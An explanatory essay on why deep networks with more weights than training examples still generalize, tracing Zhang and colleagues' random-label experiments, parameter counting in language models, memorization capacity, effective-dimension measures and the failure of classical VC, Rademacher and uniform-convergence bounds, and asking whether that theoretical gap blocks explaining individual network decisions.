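# Why deep networks with more weights than training data are hard to explain

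## What is the argument that large networks resist explanation?

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Most current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and generating text use deep neural networks. The arithmetic depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers using examples paired with correct answers.

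Many networks have far more weights than training examples, yet they often predict well on new data. Statisticians long warned against such models because they can match every training example and still fail on new ones. Researchers have been asking why large networks succeed since at least the 1990s, and there is no settled answer. Some people conclude that if theory cannot explain this success, it also cannot explain what happens inside a network or why the network made a particular decision. This matters to anyone who has to justify or contest a network's decision.

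### Weights, training and error

A network is a function, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the complete list of weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sums. A common rule replaces negative numbers with zero. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function, L(θ), measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

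θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Most training programs use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time. They repeat the step many thousands of times, and no engineer picks the final value of any weight.

Large networks are hard to explain even though researchers have access to all their parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every weight, slope and intermediate value at every moment of training. It identifies complexity as the obstacle, since the weights, the data and the training rule all interact.

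For their much-cited paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including "ship". It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for checking the result. One of the networks, a reduced version of an image classifier called Inception, has 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for every training photograph. Its input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, 2,352 numbers in all. Its output is ten scores, one per class, and the highest score decides the label. Suppose someone gives the trained network a new photograph of a grey hull on grey water, and the score for "ship" is highest.

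A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The generalization gap is the difference between the two. Zhang and colleagues trained the small Inception network without the usual regularizers, which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. The network labelled all 50,000 training photographs and 85.75% of the test photographs correctly, so it had a training error of zero, a test error of 14.25%, and a generalization gap of 14.25 percentage points. Random guessing among ten classes would give a test error of 90%.

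Fitting the training data with zero error, or practically zero, is interpolation. A network with more weights than it needs for that is overparameterized.

The test figure is reliable. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary on the paper, gives the standard argument that accuracy on the held-out photographs predicts accuracy on future photographs, within a margin anyone can calculate, if both sets are independent samples from the same source. For 10,000 test photographs and an accuracy near 86%, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points either way. One can therefore know quite precisely how often the network will be right without knowing why.

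### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The network has far more weights than training inputs.
2. Existing theory predicts that a model of this kind will do badly on new data.
3. The network does well on new data.
4. Existing theory therefore does not account for the network's success.
5. Existing theory can therefore explain neither the network's internal structure nor any single decision it makes.

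The first step compares the CIFAR-10 classifier's roughly 1.65 million weights with its 50,000 training photographs. These counts are clear, but they may not be the right comparison, since a network's freedom can be measured in other ways, such as by an "effective" number of parameters.

The second step has a long tradition. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, recall a joke that the physicist Enrico Fermi attributed to John von Neumann, who claimed he could fit an elephant with four parameters and wiggle its trunk with a fifth. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) notes that most classical texts on statistics and machine learning include a rule of thumb that models which fit noisy data too well will not generalize. According to the survey, the rule took hold so firmly that many people use the word "overfitting" both for fitting the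 data suspiciously well and for predicting badly as a result, without distinguishing the two.

The rule guards against models that only memorize. *NN Generalization* (Isola, 2024), from a lecture course at MIT, compares such a model to a filing cabinet that stores each training input with its answer and does nothing else. Its training error is zero, but it cannot label a photograph it has not stored. A network with 33 weights per photograph may well be large enough to memorize its training data in this way. Zhang and colleagues gave this concern some support by showing that the same architecture could also fit randomly assigned labels.

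A perfect fit to the training data does not determine how a model will label other data. Mingard and colleagues count the possibilities: with C classes and T test inputs, there are C^T ways to label the test set. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and 10,000 test photographs, which gives 10^10,000 labellings. All of them are compatible with zero training error, but only one is entirely correct, and a labelling drawn at random would get about 1,000 photographs right. They assume that a highly expressive network can represent all or nearly all of these labellings, yet training arrives at one of the rare accurate ones.

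That is the success in step 3, though 85.75% is modest, since the network still gets about one new photograph in seven wrong. It counts as a success against the expectation in step 2, and the puzzle would remain if the figure were a few points higher or lower. Mingard and colleagues separate the basic question of why overparameterized networks predict well at all from the question of how to improve a decent network, which occupies most engineers. For example, training the small Inception network on randomly cropped copies of the photographs raised its test accuracy to 89.31%. Such gains matter in practice, but they do not affect the argument, which concerns the basic question.

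Statements by specialists in the field support step 4. Mingard and colleagues found no consensus in 2023 on why overparameterized networks work so well, and Isola told students a year later that the right measure of a network's complexity was still an open question. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a future theory, agree that networks generalize better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. How much the newer theories have added is a separate question, and the strength of the step depends on what "existing theory" means.

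### Three things one may want explained

Someone who asks for an explanation of the CIFAR-10 classifier could be asking for any of three things.

The *training question* is why this procedure, applied to these 50,000 photographs, produced weights that also label new photographs well. It concerns how the data, the network's design and the path gradient descent took affect performance on photographs in general. The number of weights alone is not enough to answer it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plainer network on CIFAR-10, with three fully connected layers of 512 units and 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than the small Inception network has. Without regularizers it too fitted every training photograph, but it labelled only 52.39% of the test photographs correctly. The two networks had the same training data, the same training error and nearly the same number of weights, yet their test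 accuracies differed by 33 points. An answer to the training question has to explain such a difference.

The *computation question* is how the finished network turns the 2,352 numbers of a photograph into ten scores. Some early layers may respond to edges, and later ones to a horizon or the outline of a hull, or the network may rely on something that no person would think to look for. The question concerns one fixed setting of the 1,649,402 weights, so it would be the same if someone had found those numbers by luck, without any training.

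The *decision question* is why the network labeled this photograph "ship". It may have relied on the hull or on the water around it. If it relied on the water, it might also label a seaplane on the same water "ship". A good answer would identify what in the image, the weights or the training data led to the label, and what change would have led to a different one. Someone who wants to challenge a decision usually needs this kind of answer.

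Steps 1 to 4 address only the training question. They cover weights and training inputs, predictions about new data, and the failure of a theory of prediction. Step 5 then draws a conclusion about the computation and decision questions, which the earlier steps don't mention.

Isola's filing cabinet shows that this inference does not follow automatically. The cabinet's entire computation can be described in a sentence, and each of its answers can be explained by pulling out the matching file, yet it does not generalize at all. So we can explain a mechanism whose predictions are useless, and there is no obvious reason why we couldn't also explain one whose predictions are good for unknown reasons. Conversely, explaining why a network generalizes may not explain its individual answers. If a theorist proved why networks like the small Inception model get about 86% of new photographs right, the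 proof would hold for photographs on average and might explain nothing about grey hulls. The researcher Gintare Karolina Dziugaite made a related remark to Communications of the ACM, saying that accuracy measured on held-out data is quite precise but "essentially silent" as an explanation.

The argument therefore needs another premise to link the training question to the other two. One candidate is that size alone prevents explanation, because nobody can follow 1.65 million numbers at once. Another is based on how a network stores what it has learned. An article in Scientific American describes this information as diffuse, held in the strengths of many connections, whereas a conventional database keeps each item at a specific location. In the article, the computer scientist Pierre Baldi compares it to the first digit of a phone number in someone's memory, which is probably stored in a bunch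 of synapses not far from the other digits. Both claims are worth considering, but they are about the finished network, and solving the puzzle of generalization would not make either more or less true. Someone who relies on them has in effect given up steps 1 to 4 and started a different argument.

### Where the puzzle comes from

The puzzle is older than the networks that made it famous. The statistician Leo Breiman set it down in a short commentary after reviewing submissions to NIPS, the main neural network conference (now NeurIPS). Breiman (1995), in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, complained of too many theorems and too much fashion in the field and asked for more scientific inquiry. He was not overawed by neural networks. One of them, at the Mayo Clinic, had told images of healthy bones from images of diseased ones with 95% accuracy on test data, and he noted that a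 crude run of a decision-tree method had reached 96%. He then listed four questions about neural networks that he considered largely unanswered:

- why networks with very many parameters do not overfit their data;
- what their effective number of parameters is;
- why backpropagation, the method that calculates the slopes for gradient descent, does not head for a poor local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere;
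- when one should stop training and use the weights one has.

All four questions are versions of the training question or closely related to it. Although Breiman had a medical classifier at hand, he did not include the question of why the network had called a particular bone diseased, which a patient would ask.

Mingard and colleagues, who reprint the list, judge that its questions remained surprisingly relevant 28 years later, and they credit Zhang and colleagues with introducing the first one to a new generation of researchers. Zhang and colleagues also tied that question to interpretability. In their opening paragraph, they ask what distinguishes networks that generalize well from those that do not, and they expect a satisfying answer to "help to make neural networks more interpretable" and to lead to more principled designs. Their experiments measure how well networks fit and predict,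 but do not test that expectation.

The sentence probably comes closer than anything else in this literature to connecting step 4 to step 5, but it is weaker than the argument needs. It says that an answer to the training question would help with interpretation. This implies that researchers without the answer lack one source of help, but they may have others. A mechanic can trace a fault in an engine without a theory of combustion, though the theory might well speed up the work.

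Simon and colleagues hold a similar hope a decade later, but they assign the two jobs to different fields. The theory they expect, "learning mechanics", would describe the training process mainly through coarse aggregate statistics, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. Mechanistic interpretability, which they liken to biology, would work out the mechanisms inside a particular trained network. They expect each field to support the other. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers have gone ahead without the theory.

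## Do networks really have more weights than training inputs?

Step 1 of the argument is true of the CIFAR-10 classifier if an input is a whole photograph. But "input" could also mean one of the numbers that make up a photograph, and for a language model it usually means a token (a word or piece of a word). The ratio of weights to inputs depends heavily on which meaning is used. The small Inception network, which has 1,649,402 weights, is an example.

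| What one counts in the CIFAR-10 training data | Amount | Weights per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50,000 | 33 |
| Numbers in one photograph | 2,352 | 701 |
| Numbers in all the photographs together | 117,600,000 | 0.014 |
| Bits needed to write down all the labels | about 166,000 | 10 |

In the third row, there are 71 pixel values for every weight, so the network has too few weights to store a copy of the photographs. But to memorize the labels, it only has to tell the photographs apart and attach the right label to each. A label for one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits.

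Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can produce any desired output for each of n examples, where each example consists of d numbers. In their construction, the first d weights turn each example into a position on a line. The network has one hidden unit per example, with a threshold just below that example's position, and the unit outputs zero for every example at a lower position. One can therefore start from the lowest position and choose each unit's output weight to make the next answer correct without changing the earlier ones. The n thresholds and n output weights bring the total to 2n + d. For CIFAR-10 this is 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many weights. The proof does not apply directly to Inception because its design is different, but the network did fit random labels in practice.

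For memorizing, then, the number of examples is the count that matters most, and step 1 is right about this classifier.

### Language models

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Every token is therefore a training example with its own correct answer. The recipe associated with the 2022 model Chinchilla was meant to produce the best model from a fixed amount of training computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give this recipe as 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights would need 1.4 trillion tokens.

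Developers have since trained on far more tokens per weight, because a small model that has trained for longer is cheaper to run. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per weight. Kim and colleagues put the ratio used in 2025 at around 2,000.

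One could object that tokens from the same document are not independent examples, so we should count documents instead. If the average document had a thousand tokens, Llama 3's training text would still contain nearly two documents for every weight.

So step 1 is false for these models during pretraining as it is usually done. Someone who wants to apply the five-step argument to a chatbot must either change the first step or apply the argument to a different phase of training.

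### When the weights outnumber the data again

Fine-tuning is one such phase, in which a developer continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often for a single task. A model with 335 million weights that is fine-tuned on 10,000 labelled sentences has 33,500 weights per sentence.

Most of this freedom seems unnecessary. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model of that size, in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Each number shifts the model's weights jointly along a fixed direction. This does not mean that the other directions are useless, since fine-tuning starts from everything the model learned in pretraining. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the figure of 200 relates to the complexity of the pretrained model.

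Pretraining itself may again use more weights than training tokens if text runs short. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold per year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. To imitate a future with plenty of computation and little text, they fixed the training data at 200 million tokens and trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights, or seven weights per token.

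With the standard recipe, the old warning about large models came true. Too many passes through the same text made predictions on new text worse, and so, eventually, did too many weights. The model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had tuned the number of passes and the learning rate for each size. They then strengthened weight decay, a regularizer that pulls every weight towards zero during training, to about 30 times its usual value for the largest models. With this change the loss on new text fell steadily as the models grew. They fitted the curve

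loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. It gives about 3.78 for 150 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. No single model trained in this way should get below 3.43, however large, if the curve holds beyond the four sizes tested. Yet averaging the predictions of three separately trained models with 300 million weights each was enough to beat that limit.

With the same seven weights per token, the model was worse under one training recipe and better under the other. Weight decay had mattered much less in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where it raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

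### How much a weight can hold

Another way to compare a network with its data is to measure both in bits. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a language model can store by training it on text with no patterns to learn, so that the model could only memorize it.

The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and ranged from about 100,000 to 20 million weights. The training data were strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704. Earlier tokens don't help predict later ones, so a model can predict a string better than chance only if it has stored something about that string.

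The trained model's probabilities show how much it has stored. If it assigns a string the probability p, a standard coding method can use the model to write the string in about −log₂ p bits. If a 704-bit string takes only 100 bits this way, the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with more and more strings until the total stopped growing. They took the highest total as the model's capacity.

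The measured capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings. When the researchers doubled the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These capacities are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss settings of the weights that would store more.

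Estimates of how much a network can store per weight also vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test with random labels on another family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and reports 0.78 bits per weight.

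Even at the lowest of these values, the small Inception network could store about 1.3 million bits, nearly eight times what the CIFAR-10 labels require. The measurements are for transformers, so this is only a rough estimate for an image classifier. Llama 3, by contrast, has 8 billion weights, which at 3.6 bits per weight could hold 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each token of its training text. It cannot have stored more than a tiny fraction of that text word for word, so most of its correct predictions must rely on patterns that many passages share.

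Morris and colleagues saw this change in models trained on real web text, which they cut into 64-token pieces after removing duplicates. When the data fit within a model's capacity, the model mostly memorized it. As the data grew beyond that capacity, the model memorized less and less about individual pieces. Its loss on new text peaked near the crossover and then fell. The peak is part of the "double descent" curve that often appears as models or datasets grow. They suggest that the model may generalize because it can no longer store each piece separately and has to share information between pieces.

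They also tested whether the models could complete a training piece from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small sets completed every piece. Models trained on large sets completed training pieces hardly more often than pieces they had never seen, so a correct completion was no longer a sign that the model had memorized that piece. This result holds for text without duplicates, but might not hold for a passage that occurs thousands of times on the web.

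### Counting directions instead of weights

Breiman's question about the effective number of parameters arises because the raw count can be far too high. For example, if a model's output is (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₁₀₀₀) · x, the model has a thousand weights, but only their sum affects the output, so the data can determine only that sum.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived a measure from the early 1990s that handles such cases. It starts from the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. In some directions in weight space, a small step away from the trained weights makes the loss rise steeply, which means that the training data have fixed the weights there. In others the loss hardly changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has one eigenvalue λ for each of a set of perpendicular directions, and λ is large where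 the loss curves sharply. The effective dimension is

N_eff = Σ λ / (λ + α)

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues and α is a positive constant. A direction with λ much larger than α adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with λ much smaller than α adds nearly 0.

With α = 1, a network with 10 eigenvalues of 100 and a million eigenvalues of 0.000001 has 1,000,010 weights but only about 11 effective parameters. Each of the ten steep directions contributes 100/101, for a total of 9.9, and each of the million flat directions contributes about 0.000001, for a total of 1.0.

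The effective dimension depends on α, which expresses how strongly one expected the weights to be near zero before seeing any data. With α = 0.01, the same network has an effective dimension of about 110, and with α = 0.000001, it has one of about 500,010. An effective dimension therefore means little unless one knows which α was used to compute it.

Maddox and colleagues proved that n training examples can determine a linear model's weights along at most n directions, because each example supplies one equation. A linear model with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training examples would therefore have about 1.6 million directions in which one could move the weights without changing any prediction on the training data.

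Deep networks are not linear, so the researchers tested a small one with 2,181 weights, trained to classify 1,000 points in a plane. They moved its weights by half the length of the weight vector along the 500 flattest directions, and the network still labelled all the points as before. A step about a hundredth as long in the three steepest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes. They also trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Among those with almost no training loss, the wider ones had more weights but a lower effective dimension, and they predicted better.

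Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses such results to argue that surplus weights are not very puzzling. A larger network can be more strongly biased toward simple solutions, and Wilson thinks long-established theory can describe that bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which networks of this size count as simple. Wilson disagrees, but bases this mainly on how far a trained network can be compressed, and treats effective dimension as an aid to intuition.

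That caution is needed because rescaling a network's weights can change its effective dimension without changing its outputs. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying the weights going into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 leaves every output the same. But the curvatures change by a factor of 100, some up and some down, and the effective dimension changes with them. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks whose weights enter the calculation in the same way. Wilson also concedes that it is easy to construct flat solutions that generalize no better than sharp ones.

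Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, count parameters without using curvature at all. Many statistical methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, and the question is how widely each prediction spreads its reliance over them. If s₁, …, sₙ are the shares of the n training labels in one prediction, the effective number of parameters is

p = n × (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

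averaged over the inputs of interest. Suppose a method has 10,000 stored examples and answers with the label of the closest one. A single share is 1 and the others are 0, so p = 10,000. If it averages the ten closest labels instead, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and p = 1,000. Neither version has any trained weights.

Curth and colleagues applied this measure to earlier experiments with decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression, where test error had risen and then fallen again as the raw number of parameters grew. In the tree experiment, the original researchers grew a single tree as far as it could go, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. Both changes add parameters, but averaging spreads each prediction over more training labels. The effective number of parameters for new inputs therefore rose during the first phase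 and fell during the second. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this effective number, they got the U-shaped curve from older textbooks, in which error falls and then rises with complexity.

They deliberately left deep networks out. They also criticized the curvature-based measure. They argued that it cannot explain the second fall in error for linear regression because it does not decrease there, although Maddox and colleagues had presented a linear example in which it did. In a follow-up, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar turned to deep networks. They approximated a trained network by a sequence of small linear steps and used these to construct measures that help predict its performance.

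The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They consider the volume of surrounding weight space where the loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^q, where q is the learning coefficient. In a "regular" model, where every weight has its own separate effect, q is half the number of weights.

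Two losses with two weights each show that q need not equal half the number of weights. For w₁² + w₂², the loss is a round bowl and q = 1, which is half the number of weights. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the minimum extends along two crossing lines. A much larger volume of weights then has nearly minimal loss, and q is only 1/4. This second value can't be found from the curvature where the lines cross, because all the second derivatives there are zero.

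Nobody can work out q for a large network by hand, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by making controlled random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the correct value is known from theory. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with various learning rates and batch sizes. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave a lower learning coefficient and better test accuracy, even though the number of weights stayed the same and most of the networks had almost no training loss.

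Urdshals and colleagues extended the estimates to the Pythia family of language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with a higher learning coefficient were generally harder to compress. This is a useful check on the estimates, since the true coefficients of large transformers are unknown. General formulas for the coefficient are still largely missing even for networks with only three layers, for which *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides upper limits. For the small Inception network, the only exact count available is the raw number of weights.

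## Why did classical theory say such networks should fail?

Step 2 of the argument claims that existing theory predicts failure for a model with far more weights than training examples. The theory in question is statistical learning theory, which tries to limit the generalization gap by proof. Its results usually have the form

test error ≤ training error + a penalty for complexity

where the penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. "Test error" here means the error on all future data from the same source. The small Inception network has a training error of zero on CIFAR-10, so any guarantee for it depends entirely on the penalty.

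### A guarantee for every function at once

If someone chooses a function before looking at any data and then counts its mistakes on n independent examples, the share of mistakes will probably be close to the true error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which says the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.00009. The same reasoning supports step 3, because the network is already fixed when it is run on the test photographs.

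It does not apply to the training photographs, because training uses them to choose the function. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all ten right. That person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next toss correctly. Likewise, a network could make no errors on the training photographs and still do no better than chance on new ones.

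The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and test error are close for every function in the hypothesis class at once. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions the network could compute under some setting of its weights, so the guarantee holds for whichever function training picks. If the class H contains a finite number of functions, |H|, one can add up their separate probabilities of a misleading result. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

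gap ≤ √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound includes the term ln(2|H|) because it has to hold for every model in the class. If each of the small Inception network's 1,649,402 weights is a 32-bit number, there are up to 2^52,780,864 settings, and the bound on the gap is about 19, or 1,900%. With 50,000 photographs, the bound can guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points with 95% probability only if the model has no more than about 11 such weights.

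### VC dimension

Many settings of the weights give the same labels on any particular set of data, so counting settings exaggerates the class. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, depends on labellings instead. For functions with two possible outputs, a class "shatters" a set of m points if it contains a function for each of the 2^m ways of labelling them. Then

VCdim(H) = the largest m for which H shatters some set of m points

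Straight lines that divide a plane in two have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of weights. Zhao gives the example of the functions sign(sin(ax)), which have a single weight, a, and an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of well-chosen points.

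When there are many more data points than the VC dimension, the class can produce only a tiny share of the possible labellings. For 100 points in a plane, straight lines can produce at most 166,751 of about 10^30. A good fit is then evidence of a pattern in the labels, since arbitrary labels would be very unlikely to allow one. A class that can produce every labelling can also fit arbitrary labels perfectly, so a perfect fit gives no such evidence.

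If we ignore constants and logarithms, the VC bound on the gap is √(VCdim/n). The small Inception network's VC dimension is roughly 1.65 million if we count one unit per weight. The bound is then √(1,649,402 / 50,000), or about 5.7, which means the test error is at most 570%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous. Lowering it to 10% would take about 165 million photographs.

The bound gets worse as networks grow, but experiments show no matching growth in the actual gap. *Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) concludes that the bound is ineffective for overparameterized networks.

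### Rademacher complexity and random labels

The VC dimension is based on the most awkward points anyone could choose, and real photographs might be easier. Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For each input, one tosses a fair coin to get σᵢ = +1 or −1, and then looks for the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses:

R = average over σ of the maximum over h of (1/n) × (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))

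Each h(xᵢ) is +1 or −1, so perfect agreement gives 1. For 50,000 inputs, R is about 0.004 for a class containing only the two constant functions and 1 for a class that can match every sequence of tosses. In a two-class problem, the gap is at most R plus a small term that shrinks as n grows.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether natural photographs and stochastic gradient descent would together keep a network from fitting random labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained with the same settings as before, without regularizers.

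| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
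| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

AlexNet is another image classifier, and batch normalization rescales the values inside a network for each batch. All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They fit random labels nearly as well, but their test accuracy was then no better than guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

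The researchers also kept the true labels and altered the images. In one test they shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, in another they shuffled each photograph differently, and in a third they replaced the photographs with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data each time. They fitted noise images faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased.

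ImageNet, a larger collection, has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-sized Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of random labels on these images, with no adjustment of the training settings. It still fitted 91.18% with two regularizers, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). On the true labels, its test accuracy was 77.84% with weight decay, dropout and randomly altered copies of the images, and 59.80% without any of them. Guessing would give 0.1%. Regularizers improved test accuracy, but the network was still far better than chance without them. They also did not reliably prevent memorization, although the small AlexNet failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on.

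If a network can fit almost any sequence of coin tosses, then R is close to 1, and the Rademacher bound guarantees only that the test error is at most about 100%. R is an average over all sequences, so a few successful runs with ten classes do not establish its value. However, Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs for n examples, so R is exactly 1 for that network.

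"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" raises a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a training method's results. Uniform stability is a worst-case property of the method and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

### What a vacuous bound implies

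The random-label experiment also shows why these bounds have to be so large. VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, and Rademacher complexity only on the class and the inputs, so replacing the true labels with random ones changes neither. On random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points. A valid guarantee based on these quantities alone has to allow for that gap, even when the labels are true and the actual gap is 14.25 points.

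So a bound of 570% guarantees nothing about the test error, but it doesn't predict failure either, since the error could be 14.25% or 90%.

The proofs of failure in classical theory concern the worst data source. A standard theorem is that a two-class hypothesis class is learnable, in the sense that some method succeeds for every data source whose labels follow a function in the class, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Part of the proof uses a data source on which learning is hopeless. Suppose a class shatters 1.6 million points and coin tosses decide their labels. Then 50,000 examples reveal at most about 3% of the labels, and no method can do better than guess the rest. This proves that a bad data source exists, but photographs of ships and aeroplanes need not be one. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the related point that uniform convergence may be necessary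 for learnability in this strict sense and still be unable to explain why one algorithm does well on one kind of data.

Step 2, as usually stated, is therefore too strong. The theorems support only the weaker claim that classical bounds give no useful guarantee for a network of this size trained on this many examples. The old warning that such models will do badly was a rule of thumb that went further than the proofs. Step 3 is true for photographs with their real labels, but it does not refute any theorem, so the conclusion in step 4 is only that these bounds fail to account for the network's success.

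### Counting only the functions that training reaches

Step 4 would be in doubt if a more careful use of uniform convergence gave a useful bound. After 2016, many researchers tried to replace the number of weights with something measured on the trained network, such as the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 image networks. Some measures looked promising, and others failed surprisingly.

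Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds can grow with more training data, which is arguably a worse problem than their being large. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of handwritten digits from MNIST. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. Two of the best-known new bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values as the data increased. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to less than a third while the bounds grew more than sixfold. These results are for training with small batches, and the bounds scaled better with larger ones.

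They then asked whether a better bound of the same type could work. The smallest class one can apply uniform convergence to contains only the functions that training produces for the given data source. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which even this class is too large for such a bound to work.

Each input in their example has a few signal coordinates that reveal its class and a very large number of random noise coordinates. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. Its output is the sum of a signal part and a noise part, and the sign of that sum determines the predicted class. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates, and count an output as positive when it favors the correct class.

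- For a new input, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount that is typically about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 10,000.
- For a training example, the signal again contributes 4. The classifier has also absorbed that example's own noise, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36.
- For a copy of a training example with its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about −32. The total is −28, and the classifier gets the copy wrong.

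Reversing the noise in every training example therefore produces a data set on which an excellent classifier gets everything wrong. This data set is just as likely to occur as the original, since the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction δ of unlucky data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. Avoiding the problem would require excluding at least one of each pair of mirror-image data sets, which is at least half of them, and the theorem assumes that δ is at most a quarter. So if the classifier's true error is at most ε, the best possible uniform convergence bound is still at least 1 − ε.

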